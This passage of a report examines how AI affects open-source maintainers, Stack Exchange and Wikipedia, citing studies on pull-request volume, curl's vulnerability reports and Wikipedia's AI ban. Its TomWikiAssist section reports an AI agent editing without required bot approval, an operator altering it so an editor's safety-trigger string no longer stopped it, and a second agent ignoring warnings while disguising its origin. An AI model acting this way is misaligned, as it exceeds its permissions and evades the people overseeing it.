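Money that goes only to the operator can still help volunteers, since nobody can edit Wikipedia if the servers fail. But it doesn't help a person who stopped answering questions because nobody seemed to read the answers. Payment by use would come closest to replacing what open-source maintainers lose. It has no obvious equivalent on Wikipedia, where hundreds of people may have written and corrected one article and many editors distrust people who write for pay.

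### Solutions that stay in private chats

AI also changes where new knowledge ends up. Suppose an update to a popular library breaks a login page in a way the documentation doesn't mention. In 2015, the first programmer to hit the problem might have posted a question. Someone would have suggested a fix, a second person would have pointed out that it created a security hole, and a third would have posted a better fix. Thousands of others could then have found the discussion through a search engine, as could the companies that later trained models on it.

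Today that programmer is more likely to use an AI agent, which tries a fix, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again until the page works. This may take less time than waiting for a stranger's answer. But the record of what failed and why stays in a private conversation, and nobody else has examined the solution, so the security hole may still be there.

The AI company may be the only party besides the user with a copy of the conversation. Depending on its terms and the user's settings, it can train later models on such conversations, which show both the problem and whether the fix worked. A company with hundreds of millions of users can learn a great deal this way. Researchers, small companies and the makers of freely available models used to have the same access to Stack Overflow as everyone else, but they have no access to these chats. The loss of public discussion may therefore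 do little harm to the largest AI companies while making it harder for others to compete with them.

Some of the knowledge still becomes public. If the programmer works on an open-source project, the corrected code appears in its repository, perhaps with a note explaining the change, and the library's maintainers may fix the fault once someone reports it. Agents can also learn by running software instead of reading about it, and AI companies are spending more and more to produce their own training data. But these sources contain less of what people used to write down for one another, such as failed approaches or reasons for choosing between two correct solutions.

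Few people have a reason to publish a solution they found in a chat, even though an agent could draft the post in seconds. On a public site, people had to post their question before anyone could answer it, so asking for help also created a public record. After a private chat, publishing is extra work for someone whose problem is already solved, and it gets less thanks than it used to because the public sites have fewer readers.

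## Cheap contributions and scarce reviewers

AI has made contributions much quicker to write but not much quicker to check, so the same reviewers now have more to check. In 294 popular open-source projects, the number of pull requests was about 7% above forecast in 2025, and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. By late 2026, most of the AI-assisted security reports sent to the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described real faults, which take longer to deal with than false ones. On Wikipedia, AI-written articles often cite real sources that do not contain the information in the text, and an editor has to read the sources to find out.

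### How more good work can lead to fewer acceptances

Suppose, as an illustration, that a maintainer can review 20 submissions a week:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that arrive | 15 | 40 |
| Share that are good | 60% | 25% |
| Good submissions that arrive | 9 | 10 |
| Submissions reviewed | 15 | 20 |
| Submissions accepted | 9 | 5 |

Slightly more good submissions arrive than before, but the maintainer accepts little more than half as many as before, because 15 of the 20 reviews go to bad ones. Another 20 submissions, five of them good, remain unread. If this continues for ten weeks, the backlog reaches 200.

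The example assumes that the maintainer picks submissions at random. If the bad ones were obvious at a glance, the maintainer could skip them and review all ten good ones in half the available time. AI makes bad submissions harder to spot, because fluent text is no longer a sign of careful work. It also makes disguised advertising easier to write. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, said at a panel that imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone used to take real effort (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026).

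Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers five days after its release because the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026). Liu cites a 2024 study that found incorrect information in about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reviewer still can't tell from the style alone which answers are wrong.

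### Pull requests in 294 projects

The fall in acceptance rates for one-time contributors is only part of what Afroz and colleagues measured. Their data cover about 1.2 million pull requests, without those from accounts marked as bots. The table shows how 2025 differed from their forecast, which they based on the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024:

| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Change in number | Change in acceptance rate |
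|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The extra pull requests add up to about 27,000 over the year. The team calls the problem "AI-DDoS", after attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests. About 95% of the extra pull requests came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. One-time contributors added only 25 a week across all 294 projects, although their acceptance rate fell from about half to about 40%. Yet the maintainers the team quotes complain mainly about strangers who submit one piece of AI-written code and disappear.

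Multiplying the change in the number of pull requests by the change in their acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of how many the projects accepted. They accepted about 13% fewer from one-time contributors than the forecast implied, but between 3% and 6% more in total. (This is a range because the team estimated each row of the table separately, and the rows do not add up exactly.) On average, then, these projects did not suffer the collapse in the illustration, but they had to handle more submissions for each one they accepted.

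An average can hide severe pressure on particular projects. At Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase alone is about a third the size of the estimated excess for the whole sample. The sampled projects are also popular and active, and many have corporate backing, so they can probably absorb extra work better than a project with one maintainer.

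The forecast had no comparison group, so the estimated effect of AI includes anything else unusual about 2025, such as any general growth of GitHub. When the team repeated the test with January 2024 as a false starting date, they correctly found no effect on pull requests. But they did find an effect on issues (bug reports and feature requests), so the study's results for issues are less trustworthy.

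### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

AI slop means low-value AI-generated material that people submit in quantity, often without checking it. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories for pull requests that someone had marked as slop, with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or labels. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened by 1,074 people.

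The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed near that level through July. Part of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop" and of labels for it. Two projects also account for about 42% of the cases. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. The median across affected projects was between four and five cases.

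Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. This tells us little about AI-written code in general, because maintainers are unlikely to label a change slop if they think it is worth accepting. Half of the rejected pull requests closed within about six and a half hours, and the typical one received a single comment. So although slop is tiresome, maintainers seem to reject much of it quickly.

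Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, the largest group. The most common reasons they did give were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense (122) and a bare judgement that the work looked AI-generated (117). Some of those judgements must have been mistaken, but only 4% of submitters objected. About 14% had disclosed their use of AI at the start.

Raskin and colleagues found fewer than 200 labelled cases across 10,000 repositories in all of 2025, a count they regard as a lower bound because many projects close bad submissions without labelling them. Afroz and colleagues estimated 27,000 extra pull requests in only 294 repositories. Most of the extra pull requests that year were therefore either good enough to deserve a proper review or bad in a way that nobody recorded.

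Reviewing can take much more time even in paid teams, where a firm can assign staff to review and the author of a puzzling change is a colleague who has to answer questions about it. Michels and colleagues cite monitoring data from software teams in which code-review time rose by 441%. If that figure includes the time that changes spent waiting, the increase in actual work was smaller.

### From false reports to real ones at curl

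The programmer Daniel Stenberg started curl almost thirty years ago, and it now has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to his *The pressure* (2026). A security flaw in it can affect a very large number of people, so the team must not miss a genuine report. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found such flaws, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

By September 2025, curl was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week, which a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed. Each report took from hours to several days, usually with several people involved, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. A growing number of the reports were made up by AI. Stenberg's slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one that named a nonexistent function and included made-up debugging output for a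 crash that never happened. The share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Reports became both more numerous and better after the project returned to HackerOne, its former reporting platform, in March 2026, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). A summary of the post on the developer news site daily.dev says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%. In a passage quoted by Willison, Stenberg wrote that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. He added that he was working longer hours than ever, so long that his wife had raised concerns.

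Models had become better at finding faults at about the same time as it became impossible to earn money by sending curl a false report. The curl figures alone can't separate these causes. But according to the daily.dev summary, people from dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in a poll, which suggests that better models were an important part of the explanation.

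Greater accuracy increased the maintainers' workload. At three or four reports a week with 5% valid, they would confirm a vulnerability in curl about every six weeks. At one report a day with 15% valid, they would confirm about one a week, and each needs a fix and a published warning. Stenberg adds in his slides that better reports take longer to assess, and that several people often run the same tools and report the same fault.

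In October 2026 the pace reached about ten new reports a day for at least several days, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026. If each report takes three hours in total and seven reviewers share the work equally, the three or four weekly reports of 2025 would have taken each reviewer about an hour and a half a week, and ten a day would take each of them 30 hours a week. In response, the team decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, where anyone can help. It also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, because AI-aided code submissions were rising steeply too.

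Some readers advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, so refusing them would have left the project with none.

### Two ways of sending accurate reports

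How much work an accurate report creates for maintainers depends on what comes with it. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the program. Aisle's staff checked the findings and contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, had only praise for the arrangement.

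Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, left more of the work to the volunteers. After curl signed up, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single automated email on November 5, 2026. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all minor, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining claim was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

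Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were the security problems announced in the email. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Many of the bugs were also theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. Some suggested patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme.

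Maintainers also have to deal with flaws in other people's software. In the October week when ten reports a day were arriving, Stenberg also had to upgrade a personal blog because of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

Finding the flaws in curl is still worthwhile, since attackers can also use AI to search for them. But accurate reports alone can overload reviewers.

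### Detecting AI text on Wikipedia

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles written in the organization's courses since 2022, or about 6%. The share rose from term to term after ChatGPT's release. People who write articles outside these courses may use AI more or less often.

Pangram rarely seems to mistake human prose for AI. It flagged none of the articles from before ChatGPT's release, and researchers who tested student edits going back to 2015 got the same result. It made mistakes with bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. These tests cannot measure how much AI text it misses. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the volunteers who clean up AI text, points out that paraphrasing, formatting and unfamiliar models can all cause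 detection errors.

People are less reliable than Pangram appears to be on old text. Wikipedia's guide to cleaning up AI text, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, cites research in which heavy users of AI models judged correctly about 90% of the time whether an article was AI-generated. Because most articles are not AI-generated, even a small error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new articles are AI-generated and that an editor judges both kinds with 90% accuracy. The editor catches 18 of the 20 but also suspects 8 of the 80 human-written articles, so 8 of the 26 suspected articles, nearly a third, are human-written.

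AI text can also enter Wikipedia through its references. The French publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Such a reference may fully support the article, but an editor would still have to check the news site's own claims.

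### Citations that do not support the text

Knowing whether AI text is accurate matters more than detecting it, and Wiki Education has some of the best evidence on accuracy. In the summer of 2025, roughly half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking the 178 articles that Pangram had flagged.

They had expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. Far more often, a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification in this way, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence did. Such a sentence may still be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the cited source.

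An editor can spot an invented reference in seconds by searching for it, but a real source that has been misused takes much longer to detect. 林 describes a Wikipedia article about a beetle that cited German and French sources. Both existed, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Someone had to find the documents and understand two foreign languages to discover this. Wiki Education's staff spent far longer cleaning up the 178 articles than they estimate the editors probably spent creating them.

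The staff checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so their result does not show how much worse AI text is than beginners' own writing, which also contains misused citations. The articles also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But the problem had not disappeared by September 2026. Ross told the panel that current models could produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually failed to link a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found at least one claim that failed verification in every flagged text from his courses.

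### AI vocabulary on Stack Exchange

Liu looked for AI's influence in the wording of 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites from January 2019 to March 2024. The study excludes Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results. Liu compared 56 words that earlier research had identified as overused by language models, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common.

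From spring 2023, the AI-associated words appeared about 14% more often than expected from their earlier trend. The largest rise among the ordinary word lists was about 7%. The 14% figure is not the share of answers written by AI, because some people may have picked up the words from reading AI text, and an answer written with AI may contain none of them.

The rise varied widely with how much people had edited answers before ChatGPT. On the least-edited third of sites, the words became about 29% more common relative to the ordinary lists, while on the most-edited third they did not become more common at all. Liu's data suggest that attentive reviewers keeping AI text out was mostly not the reason. The pattern was just as visible in answers that nobody had ever edited, and it depended on how often people revised their own answers, with edits by other users making little additional difference.

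People who keep improving their own answers may have less use for a chatbot. Many of the least edited sites are also small forums about particular products, where AI answers may have been more useful or more welcome. Liu could not observe who used AI and did not measure whether the answers were correct.

### AI as a first reviewer

If AI causes the excess of submissions, it might also help to sort them. The maintainer in the earlier example receives 40 submissions a week, 10 of them good, and has time to review 20. If an AI filter rejected 24 of the 30 bad ones and, by mistake, one good one, 15 would remain, nine of them good, as before AI. If the filter caught only half of the bad ones and made the same mistake, 24 would remain, and the maintainer would accept seven or eight of the 20 reviewed. Both results are much better than the five accepted without a filter, although one person each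 week would have good work rejected without anyone reading it.

Wiki Education has come closest to measuring such a benefit. In the second half of 2025, it checked its participants' edits with Pangram in near real time and automatically emailed people whose text looked AI-generated. It had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, based on the earlier trend, but only 5% did. The difference cannot all be credited to the detector, because the projection may have been too high and participants also received new training. Wiki Education could also email participants, involve their instructors and have paid staff revert the text. Most Wikipedia editors have no such help with strangers' edits. The result also measures how much AI text the system prevented, not how many hours it saved.

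Open-source maintainers are divided about using AI to screen contributions. In a survey of 229 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they were likely to adopt AI reviewers as a first filter, and 39% said they were unlikely to. Stricter automatic tests had more support, at 73%. One maintainer told the team that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs". The team warned that if an AI tool judges whether a contributor seems engaged, another can learn to imitate engagement.

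So far, people do most of the sorting. Maintainers closed 90% of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, and bots closed 6%. Nearly all the bots followed simple rules, such as closing a submission that lacked a completed form or came from a suspicious new account. Only two of the cases involved CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, but this count would miss any submission that an AI tool stopped before anyone labelled it.

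AI reviewers can be useful without being allowed to reject anything. curl has added AI tools that analyse its code and comment on proposed changes, and a Wikipedia volunteer has built a tool that looks for citations that do not match the text. According to 林, that tool still makes mistakes, so an editor must open the source before acting. A tool may also be unable to read sources that are printed books or paywalled articles, and several AI reviewers may miss the same errors.

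Filters help most when the submissions are bad. A perfect filter for false reports would have removed only four of the 45 findings that OSS-Scanner sent to curl. A tool that could also identify the five that affected security would have saved more time, because the team could have left the other 36 for later. But the scanner misjudged severity more often than anything else. Stenberg has found this to be a common weakness of AI-written reports, though he says human reporters are often bad at judging severity too.

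## How communities make and enforce rules on AI

A community can also protect its reviewers by ruling out some contributions before anyone checks them. English Wikipedia banned AI-written article text in March 2026, by 44 votes to 2. Open-source projects have adopted rules ranging from requiring contributors to disclose AI use to refusing all outside code. Volunteers have to enforce these rules, and English Wikipedia has fewer than half as many administrators as it had in 2011.

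### The people who make and enforce rules

Making and enforcing a new rule on Wikipedia takes several kinds of work. Someone drafts a proposal, others argue over it, and an experienced editor who stayed out of the argument closes the discussion by judging whether it reached consensus. If the proposal passes, editors have to spot violations, administrators delete pages or block accounts, and someone hears the complaints.

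Anyone can join the debates, but only administrators can delete pages or block users. English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, as the researcher Ryan McGrady wrote in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026). The number of active editors stayed near 40,000, so the ratio went from one administrator for every 22 editors in 2011 to about one for every 50 now. Part of the drop may come from rules that remove inactive administrators. In 2023, only about 400 of the 911 people with administrative powers used them in an average month, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* by Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026).

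That study, by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, covers 284 language editions. About half gained active administrators between 2018 and 2025, but 14 of the 21 editions with the most administrators lost some, and English lost the most. Departures held steady, but 10 of the 14 shrinking editions consistently recruited too few administrators to replace those who left. On English Wikipedia, 4,884 editors met the formal requirements for the role in October 2024 but had not applied, nearly six for each serving administrator. Candidates must answer questions in public while other editors vote on them, and about half fail. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also found that many eligible editors knew little about the role or did not want it.

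The group that enforces the rules was shrinking before ChatGPT, and AI has given it more rules to enforce. There were already signs of strain. McGrady analysed the 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia over two decades. Apart from automatic blocks of proxies, which hide a user's identity, blocks lasted longer over time and administrators increasingly gave general reasons for them, such as "disruption". Choosing a standard reason from a menu saves time, but a new editor may not understand what they did wrong.

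### English Wikipedia's path to a ban

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in December 2023. A few of them had noticed unnatural prose in Wikipedia articles and reproduced the style with ChatGPT, co-founder Ellia Lebleu told 404 Media (*The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*). They could repair or remove bad text under the ordinary rules on accuracy and sourcing, but deleting a whole page usually required a debate.

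In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors made some AI-generated pages eligible for speedy deletion, which lets an administrator delete a page without a debate. The new criterion, G15, applies only when a page shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that do not exist. Editors adopted it so that they could delete bogus pages as quickly as people could generate them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

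Wikipedia contributors found it harder to agree on a general rule. Most wanted one, but they rejected successive drafts as too vague or too rigid (Tech Newsday, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026). On November 24, 2025, they settled for a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It did not cover AI text added to existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

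Lebleu then proposed Wikipedia's present guideline, which editors adopted on March 20, 2026. It bans using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition, under a separate guideline. The first exception originally allowed "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), from a week after adoption, allowed only "basic copyedits".

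Wikipedia's community adopted the strong rule 116 days after the weak one, and almost three years and four months after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow's moderators had banned AI answers within five days of the release. Wikipedia's process gave editors time to try a modest rule and see where it fell short, but cleanup work piled up in the meantime. The 46 people who voted were about one in every 870 active editors, so a very small group can set a rule for the whole encyclopedia as long as the others accept it.

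### Finding and removing AI text

An investigation usually starts with a suspicious sentence. According to 林, the English cleanup guide advises editors to check whether the cited source supports it, then look at the article's first version and the same author's other recent additions. Editors can use a tool called WikiBlame to find out who added a passage. The guide tells editors to talk to the author before doing anything else, and to ask whether they used AI if that is unclear. Cases too big for one person go to a public noticeboard.

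Removing a whole page is harder than undoing a bad paragraph, which an editor can do in seconds. A high score from an AI detector is not valid grounds for speedy deletion, so editors need another way to remove pages without the obvious signs of AI use. One option is proposed deletion, in which an editor posts a notice and the page is deleted later if nobody objects. Any editor can cancel the proposal, and the case may then go to a full debate. Wiki Education proposed several articles for deletion because AI had made up their entire content, but other editors cancelled some of the proposals. The organisation thought this showed how much Wikipedians disagree about AI. Some of those editors may simply have thought that the subject deserved an article, even if the existing text was bad.

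Because some people write like language models, the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone punishes an editor. Editors need this protection because even readers who are good at spotting AI text will wrongly suspect many human-written articles. A wrong accusation takes time from the accuser, the accused and anyone who joins the dispute. It can also drive an editor away. McGrady cites research in which people who found a sanction vague or unfair tended to leave or resist, and few reformed. How often this happens in AI cases is unknown. But requiring stronger evidence also leaves more AI text up.

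### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial company Covexent, thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could add, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

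According to The Wikipedian's newsletter article *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new pages recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated and reported it on March 6. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. An editor posted a string of text that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, apparently because the operator had since changed the agent's code. The agent posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and it lost access to its talk page too. In a blog post, *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) called its block fair because it had run without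 the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, but it objected to the questions about who was behind it.

The bot rule made the block easy to justify because nobody had to show that the articles were bad. The rule was also older than the AI ban, which editors adopted two weeks after the first report. But volunteers spent far more time on the affair than on the edits, including time searching the operator's public code. Wikipedia also forbids revealing a user's real identity, but its rules did not cover an agent revealing its own operator's identity, and it was unclear who was responsible.

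On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and edited through home internet connections that disguised its origin. It stopped when they reported it. Both agents were fairly easy to catch. Wikipedia's bot rules target fast, high-volume editing, but an agent can work at a human pace. By then, a debate about agents had drawn more than 140 comments, and one editor bet that anyone taking part could run an agent undetected. The known cases can't show whether that is right, because they include only the agents that editors noticed.

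### What different rules control

Other communities have chosen different things to regulate:

| What the rule controls | Examples | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | English Wikipedia's ban; Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers; the code-hosting site Codeberg's ban on AI-generated contributions | Telling AI work from human work |
| Disclosure | The terminal program Ghostty's requirement to declare AI use | Honest contributors |
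| Responsibility | The Linux kernel's requirement that a person sign off each change; Ghostty's requirement that contributors understand their code | A person who can explain the work and answer for it |
| Volume | curl's limit of two open pull requests each and the end of its bug bounty; the daily limit in WikiVault, an AI translation tool on Korean Wikipedia | Counting, or removing the reward |
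| Identity | Projects open only by invitation; Wikipedia's approval of bots | Knowing who or what is contributing |

Projects often combine these rules. Among the cases Raskin and colleagues collected, Click refuses all AI-generated code, Transformers refuses it from first-time contributors, and typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for errors, accepts it if a person writes the description.

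Disclosing AI use takes almost no effort, but the contributors maintainers most need to hear from often don't do it. Most contributors whose pull requests maintainers labelled as slop had not disclosed their use of AI, and fewer than 2% did so later, after a maintainer asked. That sample leaves out contributors who disclose AI use and submit good code, so overall compliance is probably higher. A disclosure rule is useful even when people break it, because a maintainer can close the submission for that reason alone.

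The Linux kernel project asks contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, and holds the person who signs off the change legally accountable for it, according to Afroz and colleagues. This rule will stay useful longer than a ban, since it works the same way however good the model is. But it does not reduce the number of submissions. The project has also had to redirect duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports away from its private security list.

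Limits on volume and identity are the easiest to enforce because software can do much of the work. One automatic check at Transformers flags new accounts that copy an unusual number of projects in a day. Such checks also catch genuine newcomers, who have new accounts too. Some projects make allowances for such mistakes. The bot at Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, invites people to resubmit work it closed by mistake. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks anyone its bot suspects of using AI for a screenshot or video of the change working. This request is sensible because proof of testing is useful regardless of who or what wrote the code.

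Afroz and colleagues report that other projects now reject all unsolicited pull requests or no longer take vulnerability reports from outside. One mentoring organisation blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and several Python groups took a year off from mentoring because of burnout. The team calls this a sustainability trap, in which quick defences protect current reviewers but cut off the newcomers who would replace them. The reasoning is sound, but the closures are too recent to show whether the projects will run short of maintainers.

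English Wikipedia's ban does not bind the other language editions, which govern themselves. Wikimédia France, an association that supports the Wikimedia projects, is working with the publication Next on a moderation tool for AI-generated news sites that articles cite as sources, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026). Because the tool concerns sources, it would help even with articles written entirely by people. The German and French editions have both lost active administrators since 2018, which limits how well they could enforce any new rule. Chinese Wikipedia has its own cleanup project for AI text, but parts of the project's pages were still placeholders in October 2026, according to 林.

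### The dispute over bans

Supporters of English Wikipedia's ban mainly want to save volunteers' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models appeals to an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their work that others don't have to clean up after them. Before the ban, editors could remove unsupported claims only after checking them. The ban lets them remove a passage once they know that AI wrote it.

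How much time a ban on AI-written articles saves depends on how easily editors can recognise AI text. Suppose 30 AI-written articles arrive, checking one against its sources takes an hour, and looking for signs of AI takes five minutes. Checking the sources of all 30 would take 30 hours. If editors look for signs of AI first and find clear ones in 20 articles, they spend 2.5 hours looking and 10 hours checking the rest, or 12.5 hours in total. If newer models leave clear signs in only five articles, the total is 27.5 hours and the ban saves only 2.5 hours.

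Some supporters also value human authorship for its own sake. The editor Barkeep49 told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. Lebleu defends the ban as a way to keep a "purely human-written corpus", a phrase in the headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

Critics reply that a ban is least effective against people who ignore it. TomWikiAssist's disclosure confirmed what patrollers suspected, but an agent that disclosed nothing might have continued editing. A ban also gives honest people a reason to hide their AI use, because admitting it gets their work removed, whereas under a disclosure rule they can admit it and still have their work accepted.

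A ban also excludes some people who write with AI's help, such as those who know a subject and its sources well but struggle with formal English. The copyediting exception helps them only after they have written the passage themselves, and the translation exception helps only if another edition already has the article. Experienced editors also lose a useful tool. Those Zhou and colleagues interviewed could correct AI's mistakes and used it to take on new kinds of work.

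Jacobs argued that the community was refusing to face up to AI, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. But David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule was not strict enough.

The guideline's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's content policies, which was still a good reason in 2026. Jimmy Wales said in June that newer models invent less but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). In September, models still usually failed to match particular claims to particular sources. But as models improve, this reason will weaken and AI text will become harder to recognise. If AI drafts eventually contain fewer unsupported claims than beginners' articles, the case for the ban will rest on the wish for a human-written encyclopedia. Editors are entitled to choose that,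 but they would have to defend it to readers who may care more about accuracy.

### Does a shrinking core concentrate power?

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few leaders come to control any large membership organisation and begin to serve their own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, using records from 2004 to 2010.

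All three predictions held. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors was associated with 19% lower odds of an appointment. Administrators also did more of the administrative work and undid more edits by experienced contributors as the wiki grew. A 1% rise in the number of accounts was associated with a 5% rise in these reversals, after adjusting for how much those contributors edited.

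These were growing wikis, so the results do not show what happens when a core shrinks. Wikipedia may also differ from these wikis. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, followed the development of Wikipedia's verifiability policy and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy.

Enforcement on English Wikipedia is highly concentrated. For many years the most active tenth of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share dropped to 37%, largely because one prolific administrator changed their activity. Depending so heavily on one volunteer makes the edition fragile.

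There is less evidence that the core wants to keep others out, as Michels expected leaders to. Many of the 805 administrators on six editions who answered the Foundation's survey called recruiting new administrators an essential priority. Administrators also remain answerable to other editors, who can see nearly everything administrators do in public logs and can have their powers removed.

Procedure also limits how communities enforce their rules, though imperfectly. Wikipedia's community banned the site's co-founder, Larry Sanger, for canvassing, which means recruiting people to sway a discussion. The ban took effect before the required 72 hours of debate were over. It was lifted, then restored once the time had passed, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned from Site for Canvassing*. Sanger called the process mob rule.

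A small group can gain influence without seeking it, because its members take part when others don't. Lebleu co-founded the cleanup project, proposed the AI ban and, as an administrator, warned Sanger two months before that case. Any editor could have opposed the ban, and two did. But editors discuss Wikipedia's policies far less than they did in 2007, and with fewer people taking part, there is less chance that one of them will know why a mistaken proposal is wrong.

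## Korean Wikipedia's AI translation tool

Most of the largest Wikipedia editions have responded to AI mainly with restrictions. Volunteers on Korean Wikipedia instead built WikiVault, an AI tool that translates articles from English Wikipedia. In its first ten months, 55 editors used it to create 11% of the edition's new articles and add 27% of its new text. They published translations faster than the community could review them, and in February 2026 the community limited how much each person could translate in a day.

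### Why Korean editors wanted it

One editor told Song and colleagues that Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. That would give each Korean Wikipedia contributor about four times as many articles to look after as a contributor to English Wikipedia. The editor also said that long-standing contributors were getting older and that their jobs left them less time.

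Korean-language sources are scarce on many subjects, so editors often add articles by translating them from other languages. This was slow. Google Translate and ordinary chatbots mishandled wikitext, the markup that produces Wikipedia's links, footnotes and fact boxes. The Wikimedia Foundation's own translation tool, released in 2014, was designed to handle wikitext but struggled with features that differ between editions. Machine translators also mix up Korean's several levels of politeness, according to a Korean newsletter essay that the editor grapesurgeon summarised in *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*.

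ChatGPT's release had alarmed the community, but by late 2024 editors were discussing AI-assisted editing on their main public forum, the Village Pump. One obstacle was the recurring cost of using a commercial model. Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the Korean projects, already funded tools made by volunteers, and it worked out a proposal with an experienced contributor. The tool took a month to design and another to build.

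### How WikiVault translates an article

1. The editor chooses an English article, or part of one, and can add instructions for the model.
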